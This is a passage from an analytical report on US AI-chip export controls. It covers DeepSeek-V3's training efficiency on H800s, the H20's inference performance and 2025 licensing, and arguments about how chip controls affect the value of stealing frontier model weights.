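DeepSeek also limited the number of servers each token could be sent to. Without a limit, a token's eight experts could be in eight different servers, and the token would have to be sent over the network eight times. DeepSeek placed 32 of each layer's experts in each server and let the router choose a token's experts from at most four servers. The token crosses the network once per server and then travels over NVLink to the right chips. Because of the four-server limit, the router sometimes has to skip a better-matching expert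 in a fifth server. The communication software also became more complicated.

Finally, DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of the large multiplications and for sending tokens to the experts. The results came back at 16 bits to preserve accuracy. With 16-bit numbers in both directions, a token with experts in eight servers would generate about 229 kilobytes of network traffic per layer. Using four servers and sending tokens at 8 bits reduces this to at most 86 kilobytes.

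Eight-bit numbers cover a small range, and one unusually large value can reduce the precision of the others that share its scale. DeepSeek therefore gave every group of 128 activations, and every block of 128 by 128 weights, its own scaling factor. It also found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up 8-bit products, which caused errors of up to nearly 2 percent in one test. To limit these errors, the software moved partial sums to more precise circuits after every 128 products. DeepSeek kept attention, the router and several other sensitive parts at higher precision. On two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, it found that the training error differed from that of 16-bit training by less than 0.25 percent.

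Much of this engineering had little to do with export controls. Limiting each token to four servers and sending data in 8-bit form both reduced traffic on the cluster network, which is equally fast for H800s and H100s, so developers with H100s could save time in the same way. The slower NVLink gave DeepSeek a reason to avoid tensor parallelism, but NVLink seems to have had spare capacity for the expert traffic. DeepSeek calculated that it could pass a token to an average of 3.2 experts per server without causing extra delay. V3 needed an average of only two per server when a token went to four servers.

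The engineers' requests to chip makers also mostly concern how chips handle communication rather than link speed. In the technical report, they asked for a separate processor to take over the work of the 20 reserved units, and for hardware that lets software treat NVLink and the cluster network as one. For 8-bit training, they wanted more precise addition and built-in support for scaling small groups of numbers. Zhao and colleagues later also asked for ways to prioritize urgent traffic, fast direct links between GPUs and general-purpose processors, and better detection of errors that corrupt results without stopping the run.

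Zhao and colleagues make their clearest case for much faster links when they discuss inference. They consider a system in which each chip holds one expert and processes 32 tokens at a time. At 50 GB/s, the time spent moving data between chips would alone limit V3 to about 67 tokens per second for each user. With NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack that links 72 chips at 900 GB/s each way, the theoretical limit would be about 1,200. A developer can still run a large mixture-of-experts model over slow links, but users can get their answers more slowly.

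### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million GPU hours at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. Besides the main run, those hours include 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, which turns the raw model into a usable assistant.

DeepSeek stated that its reported cost for training V3 left out earlier research and trial runs on model designs, methods and data. The figure also excludes the price of buying the chips. Renting 2,048 H800s for a full year at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $36 million, more than six times the reported cost of the run. Post-training drew on outputs from DeepSeek's R1 series of reasoning models, whose development cost is not included either.

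Developing the ability to train V3 therefore cost much more than $5.6 million, though DeepSeek's papers don't give a total. In *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary published by the American think tank RAND, Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim say that DeepSeek also operated a cluster of 10,000 A100s acquired before the controls. They suggest that experiments on this cluster may have contributed to DeepSeek's efficiency.

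The low figure and R1's low price drove down technology stocks in early 2025 and started a dispute about whether the export controls had worked.

### Two readings of the result

The controls can be read as a failure, because the United States had tried to limit training by limiting links, and DeepSeek's engineers had made up for the slow links with software. Some critics went further and argued that the controls had backfired by forcing Chinese developers to become more efficient with scarce resources. DeepSeek's papers give some support to the view that the controls failed. The technical report states that overlapping computation with communication would continue to work for larger models as long as the ratio between the two stayed the same. Zhao and colleagues write that designing models and hardware use together can help smaller teams compete with larger ones.

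Defenders of the controls answered that DeepSeek had bought its chips before the gap closed. RAND calls the H800 an initial mistake that the Commerce Department recognized within about a month but took a year to correct. Lin and Heim argue that if the controls had worked, DeepSeek would have had to use H20s. The H100 has 6.7 times the arithmetic performance of the H20, so at the same utilization, the 54-day run would have taken about a year on 2,048 chips, or required 13,700 chips to finish in the same time. That would have been a serious obstacle, but a company with enough money and a legal supply of H20s could have overcome it.

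They also pointed out that efficiency helps whoever has more chips, since American companies with hundreds of thousands of them could use the same methods to train stronger models. According to RAND, the computation needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months over 12 years. At that rate it would have fallen to about a sixth in the 21 months between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and V3's, so a much cheaper model of GPT-4's standard was to be expected. This reply is convincing for V3, because DeepSeek published its methods and most of them would also work on H100s. But scarcity may still have led DeepSeek to find some of them sooner. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025), a think tank's defense of the controls, concedes that there is some truth in this, but adds that nobody would advise Meta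 or OpenAI to give up 90 percent of their computing power.

RAND also argues, less convincingly, that if having less compute led to better innovation, startups with few chips would be ahead of the companies that have invested most in chips. But those companies also have more staff, money and data, so their lead doesn't show the effect of compute alone.

The best evidence that total compute still limited DeepSeek comes from the company. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in an interview quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation that money had never been the problem, and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Zhao and colleagues report that V3's cluster network design could have connected up to 16,384 GPUs, but DeepSeek installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". They don't name the constraints or say how many chips the company had meant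 to buy, but export controls are the obvious candidate.

The two readings disagree more about the controls as a whole than about link speed. RAND itself describes the H800 as matching the H100's performance. Despite the H800's slower NVLink, a skilled team trained V3, a model close to the frontier, at a utilization that would be respectable on unrestricted chips. That training run did not test links many times slower than the H800's, or clusters of tens of thousands of chips. BIS had already abandoned the link limit by then on other evidence, and the result supported its decision.

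V3 was a poor test of the 2023 rule because DeepSeek trained it on chips that the rule would have kept out. In January 2025 the Foundation for American Innovation argued that the new threshold had not yet had time to take full effect. Chinese companies still had their stockpiles, and a fixed threshold excludes increasingly powerful chips as the technology improves. Del Sozzo and colleagues later estimated that the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled NVIDIA chips had reached 23.6 times before a change in US policy reduced it to 3.54 times.

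## 2023–2025: the H20 and the value of chips for inference

The October 2023 rule limited a chip's arithmetic speed and performance density, but not its memory or links. In November, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that NVIDIA already had samples of three new chips for China, the H20 and two smaller ones. They wrote that the H20 would run large language models over 20 percent faster than the H100, which NVIDIA could not sell in China.

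| Per chip | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic, trillion FLOP per second | 1,979 | 296 |
| TPP | 15,800 | 2,368 |
| Memory size | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| Links inside the server, both directions | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |

The H20's TPP is just under 2,400, one of the thresholds at which sellers had to notify BIS. If its silicon has the same area as the H100's, its performance density is 2.9, which is also below the 3.2 that would have required notice at its TPP. NVIDIA could therefore sell the H20 without notifying BIS. Because the link limit was gone, the company could also give the H20 the full NVLink bandwidth that it had cut on the H800.

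The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed, so it is a poor chip for training. Its usefulness for inference depends on which part of inference it is running.

### Prefill and decode

Inference has two phases. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the prompt. The whole prompt is known in advance, so the chip can handle thousands of tokens at once and use each weight many times after reading it from memory. Arithmetic speed usually determines how long prefill takes, and the user sees no output until it is finished.

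The second phase, decode, produces the answer one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. With a single user, most of the time goes into rereading the active weights from memory for each token.

Suppose one user sends a 10,000-token prompt to a dense 70-billion-parameter model. At 8 bits per weight, the model takes up 70 GB and fits on either chip. The shortest possible times are:

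decode, per token = size of the weights ÷ memory bandwidth

- H100: 70 GB ÷ 3,350 GB/s = 21 milliseconds
- H20: 70 GB ÷ 4,000 GB/s = 17.5 milliseconds

prefill = 2 × parameters × prompt tokens ÷ arithmetic speed

- H100: 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP ÷ 1,979 trillion per second = 0.7 seconds
- H20: 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP ÷ 296 trillion per second = 4.7 seconds

The H20 starts producing output four seconds later than the H100 but then generates 57 tokens per second, compared with the H100's 48, so it catches up after about 1,200 tokens. The H100 is therefore better for a short summary of a long document, and the H20 for a long answer to a short question.

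### Batching and stored context

Providers seldom use a chip for one person at a time. With batching, the chip computes the next token of many answers together, so that it reads each weight once for all of them. Extra users cost almost no time until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. At 8 bits, that happens when the number of users reaches:

arithmetic speed ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

This gives about 295 users on an H100 and 37 on an H20. If memory were used only to read weights, an H100 with a large enough batch would produce 6.7 times as many tokens as an H20.

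But the chip also has to read the context. To avoid recomputing every earlier token, it stores some intermediate results for each one in a KV cache. Users share the model's weights, but each user has a separate cache. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the example of Llama 2 13B, whose weights take up 26 GB. The cache for a single text of 8,192 tokens takes another 6.7 GB. Eight of Google's TPU v5e chips run out of memory at around 16 users with texts of that length, and serving 16 users instead of one increases total output only about fourfold.

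Later models have smaller caches. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers and stores eight pairs of 128-number lists per layer for each token. At 8 bits per number, that is 164 kilobytes per token, or 1.6 GB for a context of 10,000 tokens. After loading the weights, an H100 has room for six users with contexts of that length, and an H20 has room for 15. A decode step takes about 24 milliseconds on either chip, so the H20 produces 2.5 times as many tokens by serving more users at once.

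A server with eight chips has much more room, because it needs only one copy of the weights. The textbook estimates the time for a decode step as follows:

step time = stored context ÷ memory bandwidth + the longer of arithmetic time and weight-reading time

For the 70-billion-parameter model, this formula gives the following output for all users together, leaving out any delay from communication between the chips.

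| Users at once | Context per user | Eight H100s | Eight H20s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 10,000 tokens | 7,000 tokens per second | 8,400 tokens per second |
| 300 | 10,000 tokens | 14,300 tokens per second | 9,100 tokens per second |
| 60 | 50,000 tokens | 2,900 tokens per second | 3,200 tokens per second |

With 300 users, the H100s are 1.6 times as fast as the H20s, even though they can do 6.7 times as much arithmetic per second. With long contexts, the H20s are faster again. The claim that the H20 beats the H100 by 20 percent is therefore right for some workloads and wrong for others, even before counting prefill.

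Model design also affects which chip works better. Somala wrote in *Ban the H20*, a March 2025 guest post on the ChinaTalk newsletter, that DeepSeek's models compress stored context by more than 90 percent. With short and medium contexts, this makes arithmetic more of a limit, which favors the H100. Performance with very long contexts still depends mainly on memory.

### Why large models need fast links for inference

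A provider has to split a model across several chips if it is too big for one, and may split a smaller model to get faster answers. Eight H100s that share each layer of the 70-billion-parameter model can read all its weights in 2.6 milliseconds instead of 21. However, they have to combine their partial results twice per layer, or 160 times per token. Erdil puts the delay of each exchange in an H100 server at 30 microseconds, even for a single byte. That adds up to 4.8 milliseconds per token, more than it takes to read the weights.

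In fast decode, the delay before each message is a bigger problem than link bandwidth. With 32 users, each chip sends only about 0.9 megabytes per exchange, which takes 2 microseconds over NVLink. Erdil finds that the speed at which a provider can serve a dense model rises only with roughly the cube root of memory bandwidth, partly because of this delay. By that rule, the H20's extra memory bandwidth increases serving speed by about 6 percent when a provider is aiming for speed.

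Prefill is different because the chips exchange results for the whole prompt. For a 10,000-token prompt, each of the eight chips sends about 46 GB. Sending that much takes 0.1 seconds over NVLink and 0.9 seconds over a cluster network at 50 GB/s, while eight H100s at peak speed would finish the arithmetic in 0.09 seconds.

The H20's larger memory helps with very big models. At 8 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters need about 671 GB. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, so the model needs a second server, and some of its traffic has to use the slower network between servers. Eight H20s have 768 GB and can run it in one server, over NVLink alone. Zhao and colleagues calculated that racks connecting 72 chips at full speed can serve such a model much faster, but neither an H100 nor an H20 server comes close to that.

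### Reasoning models and rollouts

The early controls were aimed mainly at training, on the assumption that inference mostly happened after a model was finished. This approach became harder to defend in late 2024 and early 2025. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and they tend to do better on hard problems when they write more. The quality of an answer therefore depended partly on how much inference the provider could run. In the one-user example, an H20 would take about three minutes to write a chain of 10,000 tokens.

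Inference also became a large part of training. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The training program gives the model a batch of tasks, such as math problems with known answers, and the model writes several attempts, called rollouts, at each. Another program scores the rollouts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. The updated model then writes the next set of rollouts.

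One common method, called group relative policy optimization, compares each attempt with the others on the same task:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

A positive advantage makes an attempt more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If all the attempts succeed or all of them fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, even though the chips took just as long to generate it.

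Rollouts take at least half of training time in most published measurements, and more when the responses are long. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) found that they took 49 percent of each training step on an ordinary workload and 58 percent on one with long reasoning. With a model of only 1.5 billion parameters, *SRT* (2026) reports an average of 65 percent across four training methods, and *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports at least 50 percent.

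The figures are higher when responses can run to 16,000 tokens. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that rollouts take up to 70 percent of computing resources, while *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that they take 84 percent of the time for a coding model and 91 percent for a math model. In the latter paper, the share exceeded 95 percent when the limit was 32,000 tokens or more.

These are mostly shares of time, and rollouts account for a much smaller share of the arithmetic. Learning from a token takes three times as much arithmetic as generating it, so if the model learns from each token once, rollouts are only a quarter of the total. Rollouts take so long because decode leaves most of a chip's arithmetic units idle. Somala says chips typically reach about 10 percent utilization when they generate tokens and 30 to 50 percent in training. At 10 percent for generation and 40 percent for training, rollouts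 would take 57 percent of the time, close to what Gholipour and colleagues measured. Chips also sit idle while the longest attempts finish, which further raises rollouts' share of the time.

The figures also cover only reinforcement learning. Rollouts' share of a model's total training computation depends on how much reinforcement learning the developer does after the initial training on text. For DeepSeek-V3, post-training took less than 0.2 percent of the reported GPU hours, not counting the development of R1. The figures therefore don't show that rollouts now take most of the computation behind every frontier model.

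Still, the H20 is suited to rollouts, the part of the work that has grown. Both *SortedRL* and *History Rhymes* name memory bandwidth as the main limit on rollouts. A developer could generate them on H20s and use chips with faster arithmetic to update the weights. The two groups of chips would not need especially fast links between them. According to *SortedRL*, one round of rollouts with a 32-billion-parameter model usually takes 15 to 20 minutes. At 16 bits each, the model's updated weights take up 64 GB, which a single 50 GB/s link can carry in 1.3 seconds.

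Splitting the work this way has drawbacks. If both groups work at the same time, some rollouts come from an older version of the model, which can make the updates less reliable. Gholipour and colleagues also point out that generation and training software can assign different probabilities to the same token, even with identical weights. Using two kinds of chips might make this mismatch worse.

Models can also write training data for other models. A developer might have a reasoning model solve many problems, keep the good solutions and train a new model on them. Somala describes a cycle in which better models produce better data, which produces better models. Each round needs a lot of inference, which an export rule based only on arithmetic performance doesn't restrict very much.

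### The case for a ban

SemiAnalysis, cited by Somala, estimated that NVIDIA made more than a million H20s in 2024, most of them probably for China. Orders rose after DeepSeek released its models. In April 2025, the think tank Institute for Progress called on BIS in *The H20 Problem* to stop $16 billion of new orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which it estimated at 1.3 million chips. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) asked the Commerce Department for the same thing. Both argued that inference chips now helped developers build better models as well as run them.

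The Institute for Progress described the orders as more than six times the size of Colossus, then the largest AI cluster, which had 200,000 chips. That comparison counts chips, so it overstates what the orders would have added for training. The 1.3 million H20s can do about as much arithmetic as 200,000 H100s, or roughly one Colossus. But they have as much memory bandwidth as nearly 1.6 million H100s, so for decode and rollouts the comparison is, if anything, too low.

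It also argued that NVIDIA could not make enough chips to meet demand, so every H20 used manufacturing capacity that could have gone to a better chip for an American customer. The sales would therefore hurt American developers even if the H20 itself posed little danger.

The Institute for Progress also argued that the sales were probably already illegal. Since 2022, the United States had restricted chips for use in Chinese supercomputers, which the rules define as systems that reach 200 petaflops (200,000 trillion FLOP per second) of 32-bit arithmetic within 41,600 cubic feet. The think tank calculated that about 2,700 H20s would reach that speed in only about 15,000 cubic feet. To stay within the rules, the three buyers would have had to divide their chips among almost 500 clusters. The calculation uses the H20's speed in a reduced-precision 32-bit mode. At the chip's full-precision speed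 of 44 trillion FLOP per second, the limit would be about 4,500 chips, but the buyers would still have needed about 300 clusters.

The evidence that a buyer had already broken the rule was weaker. Tencent's published instructions for its Hunyuan-Large model mentioned H20s, but they covered only fine-tuning, a short final stage of training. The Institute for Progress inferred that Tencent had used a large cluster of H20s, because training the model on fewer than 2,700 of them would have taken four to nine months. But Tencent might have used other chips for most of the training.

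Somala argues instead that an old chip stays useful for inference longer than for training, because memory improves more slowly than arithmetic. Somala estimates that a chip one generation old may still deliver 60 to 70 percent of a current chip's inference performance. Chips sold in 2025 would therefore help Chinese developers for years, even if later sales were banned. But the long useful life of old chips also limits what a ban could achieve, since Chinese companies had large stocks of A100s, A800s and H800s, as well as domestic chips. Somala accepts that restrictions on the best hardware would not stop China's inference capacity from growing.

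### The April 2025 license requirement

On April 9, 2025, the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip with the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof", according to a company statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs*. One reason the government gave was that the chips might be used in supercomputers. Five days later, it told NVIDIA that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters report on Fidelity's website. AMD's MI308 also needed a license.

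The government notified companies directly, and the thresholds became known through what Intel told its Chinese customers. TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Faces New U.S. AI Chip Crackdown on China* (2025) lists them, citing press reports. A chip needed a license if it reached any one of these:

| Measure | Threshold | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory (DRAM) bandwidth | 1,400 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s |
| Input and output bandwidth | 1,100 GB/s | 900 GB/s over NVLink, plus other connections |
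| Both combined | 1,700 GB/s | At least 4,900 GB/s |

The H20's memory bandwidth alone is nearly three times its threshold. The chip's link speed is probably just under the separate threshold for links, at a total of 1,028 GB/s if it has the same PCIe connection as the H100. BIS had brought back link speed as a criterion 18 months after dropping it, but the new memory test was the one that covered the H20. That test was close to one of two changes the Institute for Progress had proposed, adding memory bandwidth to the existing measures. The other was to control any data-center chip packaged with memory that already needed an export license when sold separately.

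NVIDIA (2025) had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It recorded a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and for supplies it had committed to buy.

### The case for selling, and the August licenses

NVIDIA argued that American companies should compete for Chinese customers. On its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that August, its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that every licensed sale would benefit the US economy and US leadership, and that American AI technology could become the world standard. The reasoning is that developers who write software for NVIDIA's chips will want to keep buying them, while a ban gives Huawei and other Chinese chip makers a protected market and the money to improve. NVIDIA also had a commercial interest in selling to China, which its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called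 a $50 billion opportunity, according to Fortune (2025).

People who saw little risk in such sales could point out that the H20 was falling behind. Kress said one cloud company was already using NVIDIA's GB300 racks to get ten times the inference performance of an H100 on reasoning models. On this view, American developers would stay well ahead because they had chips that Chinese companies could not buy.

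The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which supported tighter controls, agreed in a letter that August that sales could keep Chinese companies reliant on American hardware. But it warned that selling chips even moderately better than China's own would hurt American AI developers and cloud companies. It proposed replacing fixed limits with a "rolling technical threshold".

Huawei's production capacity largely determined whether the sales created dependence. If Huawei could supply the whole Chinese market, each H20 would take a sale away from it. But if Chinese companies were already buying everything Huawei could produce, H20s would mostly add to China's total computing power and do little to hold Huawei back. The Institute for Progress thought the second was the case in 2025, because Huawei relied on limited stocks of foreign-made parts. That weakens the case for selling in the short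 run, but over a longer period American sales could still discourage Chinese developers from adapting their software to Huawei's chips.

The government began reviewing license applications in late July 2025 and granted some in August. Officials said they expected the government to receive 15 percent of the revenue, but it had not published a regulation requiring this. By the end of August NVIDIA had not shipped any chips under the new licenses, though it had sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China.

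Chinese officials then publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in security weaknesses, and regulators later banned companies from buying it. A later analysis from the Institute for Progress says Beijing may have wanted to promote domestic chips or to press Washington to approve exports of a more powerful chip. In September, China's antitrust regulator made a preliminary finding that NVIDIA had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them the weakened chips that US rules required. NVIDIA earned only about $60 million from H20s under the August licenses.

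The licensed sales were thus too small to create much dependence or add much to China's inference capacity. The chips that NVIDIA had sold without needing a license before April 2025 had a larger effect. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) included memory bandwidth in a published rule on license applications for China, but it set the limit at 6,500 GB/s, more than four times the reported April 2025 threshold. The higher limit allowed the bureau to consider sales of the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20.

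## Early 2025: the argument that a stolen model needs only inference chips

The dispute over the H20 was mostly about what Chinese developers could do with their own models. In early 2025 some AI researchers pointed out that inference chips could also run a model stolen from an American company. Export controls that limit training but still allow the sale of inference chips might therefore fail to keep China from getting the best models, and might even give it a stronger reason to steal them.

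A thief who has a model's weights can skip the training run but still needs chips to run the model. How much the thief can use the model, and therefore most of the theft's value, depends on their supply of inference chips. A government that wants to make theft less valuable would have to limit those chips too.

Earlier warnings had concentrated on the file containing a model's weights. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that a rival could match trillions of dollars of investment and decades of work just by stealing it. RAND wrote in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the thief would also need computing power for inference and knowledge of the model's architecture, the arrangement of layers that the weights belong to, though the thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. RAND put the cost of inference at less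 than half a cent per thousand tokens and cited a reported $78 million for training GPT-4. At those prices, the cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which later writers have widely used. Each level describes the most capable attackers that a developer could probably stop. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) lists the resources that RAND assumes each group of attackers has.

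| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000, several days |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Up to $10,000, several weeks |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million, several months |
| SL4 | State-backed groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | Up to $10 million, about a year |
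| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion, several years |

Each level includes all the protections of the levels below it. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts, who largely agreed on what the two lowest levels require but disagreed sharply about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible in 2024 and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

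### Greenblatt's conclusion about export controls

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argued for controlling inference hardware in *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* (2025). Some people had concluded from DeepSeek's models that China was closer to the United States than they had thought. Greenblatt replied that if very powerful AI came soon, American companies' security would be too weak to keep their lead anyway, and China would probably steal both their models and their methods.

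Greenblatt expects security to be at SL3 or lower when models can speed up the work of AI researchers tenfold, so a state that wants the weights will be able to take them easily. By the time models outperform top human experts, security may have improved to SL4 at most, and more governments will understand what is at stake, so theft is still likely. Greenblatt expects security to be good enough only for models far beyond human ability, partly because AI systems will help to provide it.

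If both sides have the same models, they differ mainly in how much computing power they have, how quickly they can adapt a stolen model and how well they use it. Greenblatt thinks computing power matters most, since the models themselves can help with the other two. Export controls are then especially important, but they have to cover hardware for inference as well as for large training runs.

The conclusion follows if theft is that likely. However, Greenblatt gets one detail wrong by citing limits on memory bandwidth as an example of a control aimed at training. Such limits restrict inference more than training, as the comparison of the H20 and H100 shows. The United States had no such limit on processors in early 2025. When it added one that April, it moved in the direction Greenblatt recommended.

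### The theft in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, describes how a chip shortage could lead to theft. Its fictional companies are OpenBrain, the leading American developer, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. By mid-2026 China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, from smuggled chips, older chips and domestic chips about three years behind the frontier. DeepCent's models are about six months behind OpenBrain's. The Chinese government starts pooling its companies' researchers and chips, but OpenBrain has better models to help with its research, and China is falling behind on methods. In February 2027 China steals the weights of Agent-2, a model that can triple the speed of OpenBrain's research on algorithms.

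By August, DeepCent has deployed the stolen model and trained it further, and is two months behind OpenBrain. It is still advancing at half OpenBrain's pace, which *AI 2027* attributes mainly to "the compute deficit". China has 10 percent of the world's computing power, nearly all of it used by DeepCent, while OpenBrain alone has 20 percent.

The scenario supports the view that computing power still matters after a model is stolen, but it gives less support to the idea that the shortage is in inference. In June 2027 OpenBrain runs 250,000 copies of its next model, Agent-3, on 6 percent of its computing power and uses 25 percent for experiments. If OpenBrain has a fifth of the world's computing power, those copies use 1.2 percent of the world's total. DeepCent could run as many copies of a similar model on 12 percent of its own computing power. DeepCent mainly lacks the capacity to run experiments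 and train new models, so a control that covered only inference chips would miss much of what slows it down.

The story in AI 2027 depends on AI being able to greatly speed up AI research by early 2027, which would make a stolen model far more useful to a developer for research than as a product. Its authors later explained that 2027 was their single most likely year when they published, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. The story also depends on DeepCent getting a stolen model to run well on the chips it has, and on American security improving too slowly to prevent the theft.

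Dean, one of the five authors, explained the reasoning on security. Dean defines a developer as reaching a security level for weights if it has a 95 percent chance of stopping the corresponding attackers from stealing a frontier model within two months. Dean forecasts separate levels for algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods behind a model. The forecast for the leading American developer is as follows.

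| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Algorithmic secrets | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The forecast assumes that 0.5 to 1 percent of employees with access to the most sensitive information are passing it to the other side through 2026. It also assumes a top-priority government effort could get from SL3 to SL5 in about a year, with most of that year falling after the theft.

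Dean relied partly on polls at two small workshops. At the first, in November 2024, 21 of 27 people agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. Seventeen agreed that no company would reach SL5 without strong legal pressure and help from the government. The ten participants at the second gave, on average, a 47 percent chance that the US government would discover a theft within a month, and a 42 percent chance that Stargate, OpenAI's planned giant computing cluster, or a cluster of similar size would meet SL5 before 2028. Dean adjusted both figures upward because in the scenario AI advances faster and the government is more involved.

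In the polls, people who work on AI security considered theft likely, but those who attend such workshops may be more worried than other experts. DeepCent also steals Agent-2 in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027. This repeats the earlier forecast, so it adds no new evidence.

### How controls change the gain from theft

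A simple formula helps to compare the effects of different controls:

gain from theft = value of the stolen model on the thief's chips − value of the thief's own best model on the same chips − cost and risk of theft

The second term is there because the thief's chips would otherwise run the best model the thief already had, whether it trained that model itself or downloaded a public one. The last term includes the price of the operation and the expected damage from being caught, such as sanctions or retaliation.

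If every chip adds the same value, the formula becomes:

gain = N × (S − O) − K

N is the number of chips available for inference, S is the value one chip produces with the stolen model, O is the value it produces with the thief's own model, and K is the cost and risk. The numbers below are invented and have no unit, and K is 500 in every row.

| Controls | S | O | N | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
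| None | 10 | 8 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| On training chips only | 10 | 6 | 1,000 | 3,500 |
| On inference chips only | 10 | 8 | 400 | 300 |
| On both | 10 | 6 | 400 | 1,100 |

Controls on training chips make the thief's own model worse but don't affect the stolen one. In the example, the gap between the models doubles, and the gain from theft more than doubles because the cost stays the same. Controls on inference chips don't change the gap, but they reduce the number of chips the thief can run the stolen model on. Below the break-even point of K ÷ (S − O) chips, theft costs more than it gains. That point is 250 chips without training controls and 125 with them.

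When the government controls both kinds of chips, the two effects work against each other. If the controls widen the gap by a fraction y and reduce the number of inference chips by a fraction x, the value of the theft before costs rises if (1 + y) × (1 − x) is greater than 1. For example, if the controls doubled the gap, they would also have to halve the number of inference chips to keep that value the same.

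Real controls don't fully separate the two. H100s can be used for both training and inference, so banning them lowers both O and N. A shortage of inference chips also makes a developer's own models worse, because it leaves fewer chips to generate rollouts for reinforcement learning. The rule in force from October 2023 to April 2025, which let Chinese companies buy H20s freely, was probably the closest to a control on training alone. The 2022 limit on links was also meant to restrict training, but it slowed the H800 so little that it can't have widened the gap between models very much.

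The assumption that each chip adds the same value probably makes inference controls look too effective. A thief with few chips would use them for the most valuable work first. If total value grew with the square root of the number of chips, cutting them from 1,000 to 400 would leave 63 percent of the value instead of 40 percent. A few chips might be enough for some purposes, such as finding a particular weakness in a computer system.

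The size of the stolen model also matters. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2.7 times as much computation per token as DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion. A thief with limited computing power would get fewer tokens from the larger model, so switching to it would make sense only if each token were more than 2.7 times as valuable. The stolen model is most useful for hard tasks that the thief's own model can't do at all.

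### An illustrative example

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, H100s would need:

10²⁶ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds) = about 29,000 chips for 100 days

A rival with 1,000 H100s would need eight years for the same run. Now suppose that the rival steals the weights and that the model has 100 billion active parameters. Each token takes 200 billion FLOP, so at 10 percent of peak speed, 1,000 H100s can produce:

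1,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.1 ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) = about 490,000 tokens per second

At 50 tokens per second each, that is roughly 10,000 copies working at once. A "copy" here means a separate conversation or task. Many copies share one set of weights in memory, so the thief doesn't have to store the model 10,000 times.

The number is plausible if the chips have enough memory and can read it fast enough. Suppose the model has one trillion parameters in total, stored at 8 bits each, and groups of 32 H100s share one set of weights. Each group would serve 320 copies. If every copy has a context of 10,000 tokens, with as much stored data per token as the 70-billion-parameter model in the previous section, the weights and contexts take up about 1,500 GB of the group's 2,560 GB. The chips can read these data in 14 milliseconds. At the assumed speed, they have 20 milliseconds per token, which leaves some time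 for communication between servers. With contexts of 50,000 tokens, only about 190 copies would fit in each group, or 6,000 in total. Processing long prompts would reduce the number further.

The number of copies also depends on how the developer split the 10²⁶ FLOP between model size and training tokens. If the model had 300 billion active parameters and was trained on fewer tokens, the same calculation would give only a third as many copies.

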